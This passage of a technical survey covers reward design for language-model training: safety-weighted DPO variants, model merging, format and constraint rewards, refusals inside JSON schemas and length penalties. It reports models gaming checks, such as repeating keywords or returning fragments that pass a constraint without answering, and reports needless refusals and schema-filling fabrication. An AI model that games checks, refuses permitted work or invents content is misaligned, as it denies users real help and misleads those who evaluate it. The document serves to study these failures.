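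DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the better and worse responses, so it can fall even if the better response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls further. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, show that the updates also become small once the margin is wide, so DPO may stop reinforcing a safe response before the model reliably gives it. Menezes and colleagues report an extreme case in which a DPO-trained model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. This was one of three failed attempts with DPO, after which they used SFT instead.

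Pooling helpfulness pairs and safety pairs can produce a less safe model than training on helpfulness pairs alone. The preferred response is the more helpful one in the first set and the safer one in the second, but the loss treats both kinds of pair the same way. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B trained on such a mixture gave harmless responses to 39.7% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 62.9% when trained only on helpfulness pairs.

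### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, combine the goals before training starts. Each pair needs a label for which response is more helpful and a label for whether each response is safe. Three rules then determine what DPO sees:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
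- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Helpfulness counts only in comparisons between safe responses. Among the four invented answers about toxic gas from cleaning products, the safe partial answer ranks above the hard refusal because both are safe and it is more helpful. The full answer with quantities is unsafe, so it ranks below both.

The one extra hyperparameter, $\Delta$, widens the margin that training demands between safe and unsafe responses:

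$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - h\,\Delta)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the losing response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The winning response is always safe after the reordering. With $\Delta = 0$, this is ordinary DPO on the reordered pairs. The paper proves that the ideal solution gives unsafe responses zero probability and that $\Delta$ does not change this solution. The proof assumes that the reference model can produce a safe response to every prompt. In practice, results were similar for $\Delta$ from 0 to 20, but $\Delta = 50$ made the model less helpful.

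The main rival was Safe RLHF, which needs a reward model, a cost model and RL. Kim and colleagues trained both methods from the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs. Human annotators could hardly separate them: SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF 0.932 and 0.497. XSTest showed a clear difference:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, of 200 |
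|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 0 | 171 |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 1 | 147 |
| Safe RLHF | 8 | 31 |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 0 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO made 23 more needless refusals and gave 31 fewer unsafe answers. That would be a good trade for most products if harmful requests were as common as in XSTest, but they are much rarer in real traffic, so the extra refusals could easily outweigh the benefit. The second row shows that removing bad pairs achieves little by itself, and that the model also has to learn from pairs in which the unsafe response loses.

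SafeDPO can therefore train a very cautious model with little compute, but it has no obvious setting for making the model less cautious. Even with $\Delta$ at zero, it ranks a refusal above any response labelled unsafe, however mild the violation. Safe RLHF, by contrast, has a limit that the developer can loosen.

### Ranking pairs by both labels

Zhang and colleagues' method, BFPO, also uses helpfulness and safety labels but keeps every pair. It ranks a safe, helpful response first, then a safe, unhelpful one, then an unsafe, unhelpful one, and puts an unsafe, helpful response last, since detailed harmful instructions do the most damage. Each pair gets a target for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful response:

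| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

A negative target means that the policy should favour the less helpful response. These values come from the formula $g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 if the more and less helpful responses, respectively, are safe and 0 if they are not. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

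$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^{2}$$

Here $y_1$ is the more helpful response, $y_2$ is the less helpful one, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Unlike DPO, which always rewards a wider gap, this loss penalises a gap that overshoots its target. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to RL with a reward that multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, each shifted by a constant. BFPO therefore resembles OpenAI's multiplied reward, but it needs no graders during training.

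They trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. Helpfulness is the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| RL with a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.9% |
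| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 95.2% |

BFPO clearly beats DPO on the pooled data, but IPO, an older method that also uses a squared loss, achieved most of that improvement without the ranking. The form of the loss may explain more of the gain than the four-way labels do. BFPO also draws equal batches from the two datasets. In a variant without the $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ term, mixing the datasets at random instead raised helpfulness from 12.76 to 15.59 but reduced harmless responses from 92.9% to 88.8%.

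The evidence that BFPO can replace separate reward models is weaker. The RL run used one off-the-shelf reward model for both goals, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its scores barely separated good responses from bad ones. They also report better scores than Safe RLHF's published model and Llama 2, with far less data, but the base models differed. The main results do not include an over-refusal test, although SafeDPO's results suggest that a method of this kind is most likely to fail on one.

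### Postponing the choice

All of these methods fix the balance during training. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, instead trains one copy of a model for each reward and averages their parameters afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters of the model trained for goal $i$, and the weights $w_i$ normally add up to 1. With one helpful model and one cautious model, a developer can vary the weights to produce a range of balances from two training runs, whereas each change to a data mix requires a new run.

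Model merging requires copies with the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting model. Even then, averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. If helpfulness training raises a parameter by 0.4 and safety training lowers it by 0.4, an equal merge returns it to its starting value, and the merged model may lose something that each copy had learned. Newer methods therefore merge only the changes from the starting model and filter out those that conflict.

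In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They found merging generally better, but each model's preference data leaves some noise in its parameters, and this noise accumulates as more models are merged. Layers also differ in how many of their changes are worth keeping, so one filter for the whole network can discard useful changes in one layer and keep harmful ones in another. Their method, RESM, gives less influence to noisy changes and filters each layer separately. It beat data mixing by 2–5% and other merging methods by 1–3%. These gains are modest, and developers still have to test each merged model, because it may not score well even if the original models did.

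Model merging was still in use in 2026. Reflection merged models trained for different goals to make Beam, while Kim and Kumar merged training runs with the same goal for SEAR.

The other way to postpone choosing the weights is to train a single model that takes them as an input. During training, each prompt comes with a set of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the reward uses the same weights. After training, the developer can change the balance by changing the weights in the input. SteerLM (2023) is an earlier, related method that adds desired attributes to the input during SFT. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) applies the idea to control problems, so it provides little evidence about how well the method would work for refusals.

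A weight-conditioned model avoids the problems of averaging parameters, but it has to learn many policies at once and may respond only weakly to the weights it is given. If the reward is a weighted sum, no setting will select a balanced policy that lies where the trade-off frontier curves inward. The developer must also keep control of the weights, or a user could set the safety weight to zero. OpenAI's separate limits for different groups of GPT-6 Astra users are a coarser version of the same idea.

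## Rewarding compliance with a required format

A short program can usually check whether a response follows a required format, and the result rarely depends on anyone's policy, so format seems the easiest goal to reward. However, a response can pass every format check and still be useless, and a strict format can leave no valid way to refuse a request.

### What a format checker tests

A format reward can cover the tags around a model's reasoning, valid JSON, the syntax of a tool call, the language of the text, or an explicit instruction such as a word limit. For the shop's help box, a program could check that the response parses as JSON, has exactly one field, and stays within the word limit in that field. A response that failed any of these checks would score 0.

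Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, describe a checker that they used while training reasoning models for safety. It has three steps:

1. A program tests whether the response begins with the tag that opens the reasoning and later contains the tag that closes it. The structure score is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
2. A language model looks for runaway repetition, broken syntax and gibberish in any response that passed the first step. The quality score is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds some.
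3. The format score is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if the response passes both tests.

The first step's pattern accepts any text, or none, between and after the tags, so an empty pair of tags passes. The second step catches garbled text, but neither step tests whether the response answers the request.

### Added and multiplied format scores

A separate score covers the content. GPT-4o assigns it with two sets of instructions: on harmful prompts it rewards refusals, and on harmless ones it rewards helpful answers and marks down needless refusals. The total reward is:

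$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{structure}} \times R_{\text{quality}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* instead adds a format score to an accuracy score, with equal weight. The table applies both rules to four responses to a harmless question about testing one's own website for security flaws. The scores are invented, and the advantages are calculated using basic GRPO.

| Response | Content | Format | Added: reward | Added: advantage | Multiplied: reward | Multiplied: advantage |
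|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer, correct tags | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | +1.37 | 0.9 | +1.72 |
| Needless refusal, correct tags | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | +0.18 | 0.1 | −0.40 |
| Helpful answer, closing tag missing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.44 | 0 | −0.66 |

Adding the format score to the content score makes the needless refusal more likely, as with the refusal in valid JSON in the shop example. If the scores are multiplied instead, the refusal gets only its content score and becomes less likely. But multiplication also gives a helpful answer with one missing tag the same score as gibberish, and the refusal outranks that answer under both rules.

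Like any hard gate, multiplication also gives little training signal when the model rarely produces the format. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being correctly formatted, multiplication gives all four rollouts a reward of 0 in about 81% of groups of four. With addition, rollouts with different content scores still get different rewards, and a correctly formatted rollout gets extra reward even if its answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from models that already put their reasoning between tags.

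The results don't show how much multiplying by the format score helped, because the training prompts mattered far more. The full method left a 7-billion-parameter model refusing an average of 31.0% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 1.7% before safety training. The method included writing harmless prompts that contained the same alarming words as the harmful ones. Without those prompts, the RL data contained only harmful prompts, so the judge had no needless refusals to penalize, and the model refused 70.0% of harmless requests.

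### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on accuracy and format alone, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third term:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

If accuracy, format and language consistency are each worth up to one point, a wrong answer with correct tags and reasoning in a single language earns 2 points out of 3. A correct answer with correct tags and a tenth of its reasoning in another language earns 2.9, so accuracy still matters much more than an occasional foreign word. The language reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced performance in coding, though not in mathematics. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for reasoning that people can follow.

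The evidence for rewarding correct use of tags is mixed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that these projects usually give a reward of 1 for correct formatting and 0 or −1 for errors. It also reports that the reward may be unnecessary in some cases and can encourage reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. A format reward helps more when the starting model rarely produces the required structure, as in NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment.

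### When the constraint displaces the answer

Users also set their own formats, for example by asking for at most 40 words or for a keyword to appear three times. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow such instructions, has 25 templates for constraints that a short program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to those templates, so they wrote 58 new ones for a harder test called IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). Leading models of the time scored below 50% on it.

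They also trained models on ordinary requests, each with one or more constraints attached. The reward was a weighted sum of the constraints that the response satisfied. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | Constraint reward only | With a preference grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
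| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The constraint reward improved compliance, including with constraints that the model had not trained on. The score on school mathematics fell by only about a point, but the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, fell by more than a third. In one published example of a policy going wrong, the prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never worked on the problem.

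The last column shows the remedy, which adds a general preference grader. If $V$ is the constraint reward and $S$ is the preference grader's score, the final reward is:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the grader's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, a good answer that satisfies it earns 2, a poor answer that satisfies it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. With five such constraints, quality can outweigh a constraint, because a good answer that satisfies four earns 5 and a poor answer that satisfies all five earns 4.5.

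The preference grader restored most of the lost quality, but the IFBench gain shrank from 19 points to about 5. Shorter training may explain part of the smaller gain, since Pyatkin and colleagues report this run after 1,100 steps and a typical run lasted about 2,000.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same problem in leading models. On IFBench, models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request without a format constraint, judges rated its explanation 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only a fragment containing the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

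Comparisons between released models can't show that the reward caused this, so Yoon and colleagues also trained small models in five settings. They compared the usual constraint reward with their own method, CALIF:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable because the judge rates each response as an answer to the request without the constraint, and nobody can write a good summary in which every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the untrained model had already satisfied the constraint. A better answer could pass those checks, so training caused much of the loss.

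CALIF needs no judge during training. It measures how likely each response is, per token, under the reference model when the prompt contains only the request. A string of keywords is an unlikely answer to a question about flower prices, so it scores low. The method compares this likelihood, $\ell$, with two values from the reference model's own responses: $\ell_0$ for its response to the request with the constraint, and $\ell_1$ for its response to the request alone. When $\ell_0$ is the lower of the two, as it normally should be, the reward is:

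$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the share of constraints satisfied. The upper limit matters because repetitive text also has a high likelihood. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and repeated many phrases. Their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

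A stronger KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. On the same model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, compared with 22.2% for the untrained model and 28.8% with CALIF.

CALIF still lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, so it only eases the trade-off. A preference grader remains a reasonable alternative. In two settings, Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with one from a larger model acting as judge. Answer quality was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than with CALIF, and constraint satisfaction was two to three percentage points lower. The judge had an advantage on quality because the final evaluation used the same prompt. Reflection's judge for Beam served the same purpose as this judge.

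### Enforcing a format without training it

Instead of rewarding a format, a developer can enforce it by blocking, as the model writes, every token that would break it. This guarantees valid syntax but can make the content worse. In tests on three open models reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

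The complexity of the format matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell by 26 points when the prompt contained a long description of the required JSON. Accuracy was 9 points lower in a mode that required only valid JSON, but that difference was not statistically significant. Training might reduce these losses by making the format familiar, but neither experiment tested that.

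### Refusals inside a required schema

A schema specifies the fields a response must contain and the values each may take. The shop's schema has one free-text field, so a short refusal fits. If the field accepted only product names from a fixed list, the model could decline only by breaking the format.

One solution is to put refusals outside the schema. OpenAI's API returns a refusal in a separate field, which the developer's software can check before reading the answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a response reliably matches the schema if it contains no refusal and was not cut short. Anthropic's API gives "refusal" as the reason the response stopped and names the policy category involved. The request still counts as successful, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss the refusals.

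The other solution is a schema-valid refusal, which uses a value that the schema already allows, such as an empty field or a status of "declined". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide similarly recommends telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input does not suit the task, because the model may otherwise invent content to fill the schema.

A format reward has to give credit for whichever form of refusal the developer chooses. Suppose a harmful request comes with a schema, and the format checker accepts only a completed form. A correct refusal in prose scores 1 for safety and 0 for format, while a harmful answer in valid JSON scores 0 for safety and 1 for format. The two responses tie whether the scores are added (1 each) or multiplied (0 each), so neither rule trains the model to refuse. If the checker gives a valid refusal full marks for format, the refusal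 scores higher under both rules.

There is little evidence on how models refuse when they must use a required format. The most detailed study, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), covers questions with no honest answer rather than harmful requests. In its main test, 13 models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post, but the input gave only the number of likes and replies, not the text of the replies. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

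| Model | Free text | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always reported that it had no evidence when the schema allowed it to. Haiku avoided inventing a reaction only by replying in prose all 40 times, which broke the format and would look like a crash in software that requires JSON. Adding an option to decline solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for most open models.

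The type of field also mattered. In a second test, about support calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always invented a value for the customer's mood, which had to come from a fixed list, but never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it could write that none was available. Opus declined by returning JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient data", which a program could still parse. Usman suggests that the results may arise because developers train models more strictly to follow schemas than to abstain, but the study did not test this.

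Two other studies deal more directly with safety refusals. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that refusals of harmful requests weakened when a multiple-choice format offered no way to decline. Adding a refusal option restored them in several of the more capable models. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports the opposite failure. A language model had to label 200 prompts in a fixed structure, and its output was invalid for eight of them, each time because it wrote a refusal or a message of support in ordinary prose. Labelling a prompt is usually harmless, so these were probably over-refusals that also broke the format.

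All three studies tested existing models. None compared a model before and after format training, so they don't show whether a format reward makes models comply with harmful requests more often when a schema is required.

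## How length penalties are designed

A program can count tokens exactly, so measuring length doesn't require a grader. Choosing the size of the penalty per token is harder. Answers stay needlessly long if the penalty is too small, but if it is too large, the policy learns to stop reasoning before it has worked out the answer.

### Why responses grow

Responses lengthen during RL partly because graders can give longer ones higher scores, as Beam's helpfulness grader did. Pan and colleagues list this length bias among the ways optimising a reward can diverge from improving quality.

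Longer reasoning also often leads to better answers, so a reward for correctness alone can encourage it. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent that Microsoft trained in five rounds of RL. Over the first two rounds, the share of software problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, rose from 39.4% to 53.4%, and its average output grew from 11,000 to 16,300 tokens. The first round accounted for almost nine of the 14 percentage points gained, but only about 1,000 of the 5,300 extra tokens.

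The GRPO formula can also contribute to length growth. The original version averages the update over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a rollout with advantage $A$ and length $L$ has a weight of $A/L$. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 10,000-token answer is penalised one-tenth as much as each token of a 1,000-token answer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which removes this effect. Microsoft did the same for FrogNano, but the model's reasoning still grew longer, so the division by length cannot be the only cause.

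Training usually caps response length even when there is no length penalty, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer normally gets no reward. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a cap of about 4,000 tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had averaged 5,176 tokens across four mathematics tests. Its GRPO baseline had no length penalty but still ended up using a third fewer tokens, probably because of the cap.

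### A fixed price per token

The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount for every token, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$R = r - \gamma L$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Like NVIDIA's length reward without the gate, this penalty favours shorter answers when every answer in a group is wrong. A large $\gamma$ can also give a quick guess a higher reward than a correct solution. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens gets −0.2, while a wrong guess of 100 tokens gets −0.01. Solutions of that length are common. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 12,158 tokens on the 2025 AIME exam.

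Many developers therefore penalise only correct answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Even with this gate, the penalty can make the policy less accurate. Suppose the policy can solve a set of problems in two styles. The careful style takes 6,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The brief style takes 2,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. At a price of 0.0001, a correct careful answer earns 0.4, so the careful style averages 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A correct brief answer earns 0.8, so the brief style averages 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and training favours the less accurate style. A lower price reverses this:

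| Price per token | Careful style | Brief style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | **0.48** |
| 0.00005 | **0.63** | 0.54 |
| 0.00001 | **0.85** | 0.59 |

If the two styles have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, they earn the same average reward when the price is:

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1L_1-p_2L_2} = \frac{0.3}{5{,}400-1{,}200} \approx 0.000071$$

Penalising every answer gives a break-even penalty of 0.3/4,000 = 0.000075 per token, slightly higher than when wrong answers are exempt. The exemption therefore makes the careful style a little easier to displace in this example. The brief style benefits more from the exemption because it is wrong more often. On average, 800 of its tokens per attempt go unpenalised, compared with 600 for the careful style.

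The break-even penalty rate also varies by problem. If the brief style were right 88% of the time on easy problems, it would score higher there at any rate above about 0.000005. A developer who sets one rate for all problems will lose some accuracy on the hard ones or waste some tokens on the easy ones.

GRPO complicates this choice, because in a group where every answer is correct, a small penalty weight pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one. Rewards in such a group differ only because of length, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight, as it cancelled NVIDIA's length weight in groups of wrong answers.

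Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty per token is too lenient on easy problems. That holds for methods that skip GRPO's division step, including their own, but their results suggest that the penalty is too harsh on easy problems under GRPO. When they trained the DeepScaleR model with GRPO and a linear penalty, its answers to easy school mathematics problems shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell by almost ten points. On the much harder AIME problems, its answers shrank by only 22%.

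### Comparing correct answers with each other

A developer can avoid setting a price in tokens by comparing each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. Peng and colleagues score length this way:

$$z_i = \frac{L_i-\mu_C}{\sigma_C}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers. The length score $\ell_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and longer answers get higher scores and larger penalties. For correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the scores are about 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77.

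The stated reason for leaving out wrong answers is that they drag down the group mean. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens. The correct-only penalty above counts the six wrong answers as zero, so subtracting the group mean compares each correct answer with a length of 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and even a correct answer of average length looks far too long. The argument is weaker for standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. If both correct answers earn 0.6 after the penalty and the wrong ones earn 0, this division gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

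With a relative score, correct answers of 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010 tokens get the same three scores as the ones above, even though a ten-token difference hardly matters. The score also keeps pushing the model to shorten its answers, however short they become, because some correct answers will almost always be longer than average. But if every correct answer is wordy by the same amount, the score puts no pressure on the model to shorten them.

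### Scaling the penalty to the problem

Earlier methods, such as one that Arora and Zanette introduced in 2025, use a fixed coefficient to control the strength of the penalty. Peng and colleagues also scale theirs by the share of answers in the group that are correct:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{N}\left(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}_{-i}\right)$$

Here $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is the advantage for accuracy, $n$ of the $N$ answers are correct, $\bar{\ell}_{-i}$ is the average length score of the other correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. A wrong answer gets no length term. With eight answers, the length term has its full weight if all are correct and a quarter of its full weight if only two are. The penalty is therefore weakest on problems the policy rarely solves, where a correct answer is most valuable as an example.

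This design is weak because a high pass rate does not show that a problem needs little reasoning. The careful style in the earlier example is right 90% of the time because it uses 6,000 tokens. The formula would treat those problems as easy and apply nearly the full penalty to the reasoning that made them look easy. The penalty would weaken as accuracy fell, but only after the policy had lost some of its ability. A pass rate measured on eight answers is also a rough estimate, so the strength of the penalty will vary by chance.

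### A free allowance and a logarithmic penalty

Kim and colleagues gave FrogNano a number of free tokens, $N$, and made the penalty grow more slowly beyond it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le N \\ 1-\alpha\ln(L/N) & \text{if } L > N \end{cases}$$

This penalty applies only to attempts that finish and succeed, and failures receive 0. Suppose the allowance is 2,000 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Each doubling in length beyond the allowance lowers the reward by about 0.14, so a success receives 0.86 at 4,000 tokens and 0.72 at 8,000. The reward would reach zero at almost 300,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 under the linear penalty of 0.0001 per token. With these settings, the careful style would average 0.70 and the brief style 0.60, so training would favour accuracy.

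The logarithm protects long solutions to hard problems, but it does little to shorten an answer that is already very long. Cutting 1,000 tokens from a successful 20,000-token answer would raise the reward by only 0.01. If the allowance is well above what most problems need, the penalty does not encourage brief answers to them.

Microsoft also discarded every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, before applying the length penalty. Rewards within a group therefore never differed only because of length, which avoids the cancellation problem in GRPO. However, the policy gets no training in brevity on problems it always solves, where shortening is safest.

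Kim and colleagues introduced the penalty in the third round because long outputs were making training expensive and the models that produced them were harder to improve. Average output on SWE-bench Verified fell to 13,200 tokens, then climbed to 19,300 by the fifth round, higher than before the penalty. The fifth round also used harder tasks and allowed twice as many turns, so the rise does not mean that the penalty had stopped working. Output length grew less in training with the penalty than in training without it.

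### Budgets set by the user or the developer

RL can also train a model to meet a length target, as in L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck. If $b$ is the target, a reward for matching it exactly has this form:

$$R = r - \alpha\,|L-b|$$

The absolute value penalises answers that are too short as well as too long, which gives the policy an incentive to pad easy answers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the version of L1 that aims for an exact length had average answer lengths of 3,734 to 4,138 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model's averages ranged from 3,019 to 8,140, so L1 made answers to the easiest benchmark longer. A second version treats the target as a maximum, which removes that incentive. Both versions require someone to choose a suitable length before knowing how much reasoning the problem needs.

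LACONIC, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, instead sets a token budget $B$ for the average response and learns the penalty. Each response has a cost only for the part above the budget:

$$c = \max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right), \qquad R = r-\lambda c$$

LACONIC updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the average length of each batch. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the penalty is $0.5\lambda$ for a 3,000-token response and zero for a 1,500-token response. Liu and colleagues first tried a penalty that could fall below zero, so shortening a response raised its reward even when it was already within the budget. Training became unstable and the policy's responses became extremely short.

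They also put a ceiling on the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed in training. With a 2,000-token budget and a 4,000-token cap, the multiplier's ceiling is 1, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer. Any shorter correct answer gets a higher reward. Without the ceiling, the multiplier could rise until a short wrong answer got a higher reward than a long correct one.

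The ceiling is based on comparisons between individual answers, so it doesn't prevent the policy from choosing a less accurate style. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, each careful answer from the earlier example has a penalty of $2\lambda$ and a brief answer has none. The careful style averages $0.9-2\lambda$ and the brief style 0.6, so the brief style scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.15. A policy that mostly used the careful style would be over budget, which would push $\lambda$ above 0.15. LACONIC saves the developer from searching for a penalty weight, but a budget that is too small still reduces accuracy.

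Limiting the average length leaves some room for long answers to hard problems, because short answers to easy problems offset them. But while the multiplier is above zero, every answer over 2,000 tokens still loses reward, however hard the problem. Liu and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of their method, that the resulting policy's accuracy is at most $B/L_{\max}$ below that of the best policy within the budget. With the settings above, this guarantees only that the gap is at most 50 percentage points. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, so evidence that the method works has to come from its test results.

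### Penalising individual reasoning steps

All of these designs apply a single length penalty to the whole response, so they discourage a useful calculation as much as a third check of the same sum. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate useful steps from redundant ones. They divided reasoning into steps and measured how much each step raised the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Most steps added little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5 on their scale. Longer chains of thought contained a smaller share of useful steps.

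Their method, SWAP, first calculates a total penalty for a response that is longer than the median correct answer in its group, $L_{\text{target}}$:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

It then divides this total among the steps, giving more of it to those that contributed less:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}, \qquad r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$$

For step $k$, $g_k$ is the change in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, and $w_k$ is the step's share of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$ determines how unevenly SWAP divides the penalty. $\Delta_k$ is a bonus for raising the log-probability above its previous best, so a step that only reverses an earlier drop earns no bonus. If a response has a total penalty of 0.25 and three steps with gains of 0, 0 and 1, then with $\tau = 1$ the first two steps each lose about 0.11 and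 the last loses 0.04.

The step rewards affect only correct responses. Each step's reward also influences earlier parts of the response, because each token gets credit or blame for the steps that end after it.

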